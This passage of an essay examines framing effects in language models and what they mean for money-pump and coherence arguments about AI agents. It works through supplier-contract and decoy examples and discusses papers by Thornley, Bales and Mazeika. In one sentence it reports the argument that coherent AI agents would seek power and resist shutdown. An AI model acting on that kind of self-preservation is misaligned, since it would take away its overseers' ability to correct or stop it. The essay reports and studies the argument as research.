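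A further condition would state the usual survival rate. Any remaining effect could come from the doctor's implied opinion of the treatment. To test how the model handles a source whose interests conflict with the reader's, the prompt could attribute the report to a company that sells the treatment and always mentions survival. A model that adjusts for this should rate the treatment no higher than when given both the survival and mortality percentages.

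Using 200 treatments once each would be better than using one treatment 200 times, because the result would depend less on the details of a single prompt. If ratings vary by about one point between treatments, 200 ratings for each phrase in each condition would measure the difference between two gaps to within about 0.3 points. That is enough to distinguish a gap of 0.7 from no gap.

The experimenter could also adapt Leong's yoked design by taking the model's estimates of the usual survival rate from one set of conversations and supplying them in another. This would check whether the model's inferences alone are enough to change its ratings.

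The results might well be mixed. Suppose the gap was 0.7 points when a doctor chose the phrase and 0.4 when a coin flip did. If the other conditions ruled out a general reaction to coins, about 0.3 points of the effect would depend on the model treating the wording as someone's choice. The remaining 0.4 would need another explanation, such as imitation or a negative response to the word "die".

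## What frame-sensitivity means for coherence arguments about AI agents

Some AI safety researchers use money pumps, which are series of bad trades that drain an agent's resources, to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that a capable agent will avoid such trades, and that an agent that avoids them will act as if it were maximising a utility function. A model whose choices change with the wording may be easy to exploit in this way, depending on why its choices change.

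### From avoiding losses to maximising utility

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) illustrates the argument with a fruit trader called Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends up with one orange and five apples, three fewer apples than she started with, because she traded at inconsistent rates. Yudkowsky argues that an agent that never wastes things it wants must trade at consistent rates, and that observers can then describe it as if it assigned a utility to everything, even if it has no such numbers in mind. He accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation in complicated problems.

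Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces this line of thought to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and sets out the usual version as follows:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless its behaviour can be represented as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not choose dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI agents will act as if they maximise expected utility.

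People who make this argument often add that such agents would probably seek power and resist attempts to shut them down.

Thornley rejects the first premise because none of the theorems people cite establishes it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity. It doesn't involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Deriving the axioms from the avoidance of losses requires money-pump arguments, which rely on further assumptions about how an agent handles a series of choices. One reader replied in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorems are still relevant to coherence, and that completeness seems a reasonable requirement.

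The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). He points out that nobody has found a money pump for one of the four axioms, continuity, which rules out refusing a tiny risk however large the reward. He also doubts that developers or training would remove every exploitable preference, since doing so takes effort that could improve the system in other ways. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive in highly competitive markets. Bales accepts that the risk of exploitation may push AI systems some way towards maximising expected utility.

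### Where the wording comes in

None of the four axioms refers to wording, so a researcher has to translate each prompt into outcomes and probabilities before checking whether a model's choices satisfy the axioms.

Suppose a model prefers supplier Y to supplier X when it reads that Y delivers "80% on time", but prefers X when it reads that Y delivers "20% late". If a researcher assigns both descriptions of Y the same outcomes and probabilities, the model seems to prefer each supplier to the other, which no utility function allows. If the researcher instead treats the two phrases as different evidence about Y, the probabilities differ and the preferences no longer contradict each other.

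A framing effect could mean that the model has no stable utility function, or only that the researcher misdescribed the model's evidence. The absence of a framing effect is no easier to interpret, because a program that always picks the first option on the list would show no framing effect but wouldn't have coherent values in any interesting sense.

### A trade that goes in a circle

A numerical example helps distinguish these possibilities. An AI agent buys parts for a factory and holds a contract with supplier X worth $5,000. A contract with supplier Y would be worth $6,000 if Y's parts are well made and $4,000 if they are not, and the agent thinks these are equally likely. Everyone agrees that Y delivers 80% of its orders on time.

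Suppose people who know a supplier tend to mention its punctuality when they think well of it. They say "80% on time" about 83% of suppliers with good parts and 36% of suppliers with poor parts, and otherwise say "20% late". These rates come from the dice experiment and are only illustrative here. Bayes' theorem then gives the following values.

| What the agent has heard about Y | Probability that Y's parts are good | Value of Y's contract |
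|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $5,000 |
| "80% on time" | 70% | $5,395 |
| "20% late" | 21% | $4,420 |
| Both phrases, from two people who chose their words independently | 38% | $4,760 |

A broker tells the agent that Y delivers "80% on time" and offers to swap the contracts for a $100 fee. The agent accepts, because Y's contract now seems worth $395 more than X's. The next day, in a new conversation with no record of the first, the broker says Y delivers "20% late" and offers to swap back for another $100. The agent accepts again, so it now has the contract it started with and $200 less.

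The agent has an ordinary utility function, even though this looks like a money pump. It values each contract in dollars and wants as many dollars as possible. It also revised its beliefs correctly at each step, given what it knew about how people talk. It lost money because it forgot the first conversation and didn't know that the broker would use both phrases whatever Y's parts were like.

An agent with a memory could make the same two trades without error. If two people who knew Y had chosen their phrases independently, the agent would value Y's contract at $4,760 after hearing both, so it would be sensible to pay $100 to return to X. The agent would have bought Y after a good report and sold it after a bad one, as investors often do.

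According to Thornley, a money-pump argument succeeds only if the agent accepts a loss even when it knows in advance what trades it will be offered. The experimenter could test this by showing the agent the broker's script, in which the broker uses the first phrase on Monday and the second on Tuesday, regardless of the quality of Y's parts. Neither phrase would then be evidence, so the agent should value both contracts at $5,000 and refuse to pay for either swap. If it still pays for both, its choices can't be defended by appeal to information leakage.

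A defender of the coherence argument could reply that the system as a whole wastes money, whatever the reason, and that its developers will want to fix this. That seems right, but they could do so by giving the agent a record of its earlier trades and of what the broker said. They wouldn't have to make it ignore wording, and doing so would cost it money whenever the wording came from someone who knew the suppliers.

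### Why a well-informed listener can't be steered

A broker who picks the words might seem to have power over any agent that listens to them. But if the agent has an accurate picture of how the broker picks them, the broker can't expect to push its beliefs in a chosen direction. Let C be the claim that Y's parts are good, and let "A" and "B" be the two phrases. The rules of probability require that

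P(C) = P("A") × P(C | "A") + P("B") × P(C | "B")

In other words, the agent's present belief is the average of the beliefs it might have after hearing the broker, weighted by how likely it is to hear each phrase. With the numbers above, the agent expects to hear "80% on time" with a probability of 59.5%, which is the average of 83% and 36%. So

0.595 × 70% + 0.405 × 21% ≈ 50%

The value of Y's contract works the same way. It rises by $395 after the favourable phrase and falls by $580 after the unfavourable one, but the fall is less likely, so the average stays at $5,000.

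If the agent knows that the broker always says "80% on time", P("A") is 1 and the equation reduces to P(C) = P(C | "A"), so the phrase doesn't change the agent's probability. A broker who usually, but not always, uses the favourable phrase can't shift the agent's probability on average either. If he uses it for 83% of good suppliers and 70% of poor ones, it raises the agent's probability from 50% to only 54%, while the other phrase lowers it to 36%. Weighted by how often he uses each phrase, the average is still 50%.

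This doesn't protect the agent every time. Speakers use the favourable phrase for some suppliers with poor parts, and the agent will then overvalue the contract. But it will also avoid some bad contracts because of the unfavourable phrase, which offsets those errors. The agent does better by acting on the phrases when they are useful than by choosing blindly.

### How misplaced trust can be exploited

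The protection depends on the agent being right about the speaker. Suppose the broker says "80% on time" about every supplier, but the agent thinks he talks like the informed speakers above. The agent will pay up to $395 for a swap that is worth nothing on average. If the broker also offers only suppliers with poor parts, the agent might pay $395 to replace a $5,000 contract with a $4,000 one, losing $1,395.

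The agent has a false belief about the broker, which no test of its consistency would reveal. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and its choices maximise expected utility given its beliefs. More generally, Bales points out that agents that satisfy all the axioms are still vulnerable to fraudsters who feed them false information and to traders who know more than they do. An adversary who can't find a money pump can use these methods instead.

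To protect such an agent, developers would have to improve its beliefs about speakers, for example by letting it check their records. If the agent trusts the broker's phrase, it expects about 28 of every 40 suppliers he describes as "80% on time" to have good parts. If only 20 do, it has strong evidence that the phrase is a weaker sign of good parts than it assumed. People in Leong's cup game, who learned after each round whether they had guessed correctly, stopped responding to the frame when the speaker gained from misleading them. An agent that never sees how its purchases turn out can't learn this way, so it needs to start out more suspicious of anyone who earns a commission.

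### When the agent has no ranking

The agent in this example has a complete ranking because it compares everything in dollars. A different agent might have no ranking of the two contracts, perhaps because its employer cares about both punctuality and quality but hasn't decided how much each matters. The frame could then determine which one it chooses without giving it any evidence.

That agent seems easier to exploit. It might swap X for Y when the choice is described one way, then swap Y for X minus $100 when the choice is described another way. It has no ranking between Y and either version of X, so neither swap goes against its preferences. But it ends up with X minus $100 when it could have kept X, which it prefers. Thornley discusses a money pump with this structure and credits it to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

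Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option that is worse, by the agent's own preferences, than one it has already turned down. After giving up X, the agent would refuse X minus $100 and keep Y. The policy doesn't require it to act against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer X minus $100 to Y. Thornley also argues that the policy can't leave an agent that can look ahead with no permitted option. If every option at the next step were worse than something available now, the agent would foresee this and avoid that step. His argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that it knows what trades are coming.

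The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a 2022 book on money pumps, rejects this solution in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*. He argues that X is no longer available at the second step, so the agent has no reason to care that it once was, and none of the remaining options is better than X minus $100. He adds that an agent could also avoid the pump by having complete preferences. Thornley replies that he is predicting what advanced AI agents will do, not what rationality requires of them, and that such agents may well follow the policy because it protects them without making them act against their preferences.

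Thornley's reply seems to block the prediction that AI agents must end up with complete preferences, even if Gustafsson is right about rationality. But Bales, who cares mainly about predicting behaviour, suspects that the money pump for completeness works for that purpose. In practice, the policy requires a memory of rejected options. A language model that starts each conversation afresh has no such memory, so its developers would need to supply a list of those options with each new offer.

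### A pair of choices that wording can't excuse

Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper also contains a stronger example of incoherence than the disease problem. They asked 150 people to consider two decisions together and make a choice in each:

- **First decision:** a sure gain of $240 (84% chose it), or a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing (16%).
- **Second decision:** a sure loss of $750 (13%), or a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing (87%).

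Most people (73%) chose the sure gain with the gamble on losses, and only 3% chose the gamble on gains with the sure loss.

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and gamble on losses | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| Gamble on gains and sure loss | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

The popular combination is $10 worse whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the combined gambles directly to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

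Information leakage doesn't justify the popular combination. The problem states all the amounts and probabilities, and no hint about the circumstances could make $240 better than $250. If someone suspected that the experimenter would not pay as promised, they would no longer be choosing between the options described.

Incomplete preferences don't justify choosing a dominated combination either. A person might have no ranking between a sure $240 and a gamble on $1,000, so either choice is permissible in the first decision, and likewise in the second. But anyone who wants more money prefers the dominant combination to the dominated one. As McKenzie and colleagues note, the rule against choosing dominated options doesn't assume that preferences are complete or that wording is uninformative, so neither of their defences applies.

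The error is in combining the two choices, not in either one alone. A person who has already taken the sure $240 can still avoid it by also accepting the sure loss, for a certain overall loss of $510. That is $10 worse on average than combining the gamble on gains with the sure loss, but a cautious person could reasonably prefer it to a 75% chance of losing $750.

McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such problems are common outside the laboratory. They suggest that in more familiar situations, people may stick to an arbitrary choice once they have made it, which protects them from contradicting themselves in ways that leave them worse off. They also suspect that people tend to play safe with gains and gamble with losses because of how they process numbers. If so, the tendency may not appear for everyday outcomes that aren't expressed as numbers.

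Their reply is less convincing for AI agents, which often deal with exact prices and probabilities. A company might also run many copies of the same agent, with one deciding which profits to lock in and another how to handle losses. Each copy could make a defensible choice without seeing the other's, and together they could still leave the company with the worse combination. An adversary could use software to search for such combinations. But the loss in Tversky and Kahneman's example is only $10 per pair, on stakes of $1,000, so developers may reasonably decide to address other errors first.

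### Whether wording could excuse anything

The defence of frame-sensitive choices may be too broad. If wording can always count as part of an agent's evidence, or as part of the outcome it cares about, then perhaps no choice is ever incoherent.

Expected utility theory already faces a version of this problem. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem circular, but an observer could say that it wanted a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple. More generally, an observer can make any behaviour look like utility maximisation by assigning positive utility to whatever the agent did and zero to everything else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the AI researcher Rohin Shah with using this point against the argument that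 coherent agents must pursue goals.

Some of these reinterpretations are reasonable. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a round trip to Paris. The traveller pays to end up where they started, but they wanted to see Paris, so the trip is not a money pump. It is difficult to allow this reinterpretation without allowing all of them.

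In the early 1990s, the philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if the difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences look circular unless staying at home counts as a different outcome when the alternative is mountaineering. Broome's rule allows this distinction if avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference. It would presumably not allow someone to distinguish between two identical apples because one was offered on a Tuesday.

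The rule excludes most attempts to count a frame's wording as part of the outcome. A purchasing agent has no reason to prefer a contract described as "80% on time" to the same contract described another way, if the wording gives it no information. But the wording may be part of the outcome for a patient who lives with the memory of how a doctor described the risk. Tversky and Kahneman accepted in 1981 that a frame can change how an outcome feels.

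Broome's rule is about outcomes, so it doesn't limit what an agent can treat as evidence. The leakage account needs its own limit, and the obvious one is that speakers must actually use the words the way the agent assumes. Researchers can check this. If informed people describe 83% of suppliers with good parts as "80% on time", but only 36% of those with poor parts, the favourable phrase should raise the agent's valuation of Y's contract, and its valuations under the two phrases should differ by about $975. The leakage account doesn't justify a response in the opposite direction or a gap of $3,000. It also doesn't justify changing an answer because of invisible characters in the prompt, as a model did in Mohammadi's experiment, unless people insert those characters more often when an option is good.

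So the leakage defence isn't trivial, as long as researchers measure how people talk before excusing a response. They still have to decide which speakers to measure, because doctors, salespeople and researchers may use the same phrase differently. Someone determined to excuse an agent could search for a group whose habits justify its choices. To be fair, researchers should measure the speakers the agent had reason to think it was dealing with.

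The requirement also changes the charge from incoherence to false belief. An agent that wrongly believes invisible characters are a sign of a cheap flight can still be coherent, since coherence only requires its beliefs and preferences to fit together. Researchers who ask whether speakers really talk that way are testing whether the agent's beliefs are true. Bales reaches a similar conclusion about expected utility theory. He thinks it can predict an AI system's behaviour only if we already know something about the system's preferences and the accuracy of its beliefs.

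Defenders of coherence arguments can reasonably answer part of this by pointing to training. Developers usually train AI agents to achieve results, such as passing tests or making money, which should discourage an agent from going round in circles, even if some strange utility function would rank that behaviour highest. This is a good reason to expect agents that don't waste resources, but it rests on facts about training rather than a theorem about consistency. The same training would also reward an agent for noticing useful hints in people's words.

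### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models already have something like a utility function. They asked models which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs, then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the answers. These utilities predicted the answers better for more capable models. They conclude that models are developing increasingly coherent values, and propose studying these values and trying to control them.

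Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair of outcomes in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always picked the first option counted as indifferent. They also varied the language of the prompt, the labels on the options and the phrasing of the question. The resulting rankings were strongly correlated, so they don't depend on one particular template. But framing in the strict sense means redescribing the outcomes, not rephrasing the question "Which do you prefer?"

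Even if researchers did redescribe the outcomes, a high correlation could hide a large framing effect. For example, a model might rate five treatments 6, 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4 when it reads their survival rates, and rate each one point lower when it reads their death rates. The two sets of ratings have a correlation of 1. Yet the model would choose the third-best treatment, described by survival, over the second-best, described by deaths, because 5 is higher than 4.5. To detect this, researchers have to compare the ratings themselves, or give the model pairs in which the two options have different frames.

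One could try to remove framing effects by averaging over frames, as Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, but this treats the frame as noise. Suppose a model chooses X over Y in 90% of runs under one frame and 10% under the other. The average is 50%, so the fitted utilities of X and Y will be equal, as they would be for a model that is indifferent between them. But this model may have drawn a different firm conclusion from each frame's hint, or it may have no ranking and follow whichever frame it reads. Of these three kinds of model, only the indifferent one would be sure to choose X if X improved slightly.

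Averaging can also give the wrong utility when the frames carry information. The purchasing agent values Y's contract at $5,395 after one phrase and $4,420 after the other. The simple average is about $4,910, but the agent's valuation before hearing either phrase is $5,000. The average is too low because it weights the two phrases equally, while the agent assigns the unfavourable one a probability of only about 40%. The error is small here but would grow if one phrase were much rarer than the other.

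A better method would measure beliefs and utilities separately. After each phrase, researchers could ask the model how likely Y's parts are to be good, and how much a contract would be worth if they were good and if they were poor. If the contract values stay the same across frames and the changes in belief explain the changes in choice, the model has a stable utility function and treats the wording as evidence. If its beliefs stay the same but its choices still change, a single utility function doesn't describe it. Utilities fitted only to choices can't distinguish these cases, even when the fit is good.

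The finding that models' preferences become more coherent with scale is compatible with large framing effects. Transitive choices within one format are evidence of some stable ranking, but they don't establish whether that ranking would stay the same under a different frame, or whether it should.

### Defaults, prices and decoys

McKenzie and colleagues extend their argument to two other consistency rules. Procedure invariance requires that different ways of asking for someone's preferences produce the same ranking. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding an option to a menu doesn't change how a person ranks the others. They argue that both rules, like description invariance, depend on the assumptions that the person has a complete ranking and that the procedure or menu gives them no relevant information.

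For example, people often keep whatever option applies by default, which breaks procedure invariance. But whoever set the default may have thought it suitable for most people, so keeping it can be a sensible response to an implied recommendation. An AI agent that leaves a piece of software on its default settings may be reasoning in the same way.

The method of asking matters for gambles too. People often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose an agent would pay $5 for the risky bet and sell the safe one for $4, but would choose the safe bet if offered both. A trader could sell it the risky bet for $5, exchange that for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $4. The agent would lose $1 each time. If it has no exact price for either bet, it could protect itself with Thornley's policy, under which it would refuse to finish with $4 after giving up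 $5. Utilities that researchers fit to a model's choices may therefore rank options differently from utilities fit to its prices.

An agent swayed by a decoy breaks the rule about irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a shopping agent is comparing a $900 laptop with a 10-hour battery and a $1,200 laptop with a 14-hour battery. The retailer then adds a third, at $1,300 with a 13-hour battery. Nobody should buy it, since the $1,200 laptop is cheaper and lasts longer. But if the agent doesn't know what long-lasting batteries usually cost, the third laptop is evidence that $1,200 is a good price for 14 hours, which could be a reason to switch from the $900 one. McKenzie and colleagues cite research that explains decoy effects by inferences of this kind.

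As with the broker, the inference is only as reliable as the agent's beliefs about the retailer. If the third laptop is there because other customers buy similar ones at that price, it is useful evidence about the market. If the retailer added it only to make the $1,200 laptop look cheap, an agent that knows this should ignore it, but an agent that doesn't may spend an extra $300. An agent that can search other shops can do better than either trusting or ignoring the menu by looking up what a 14-hour battery normally costs.
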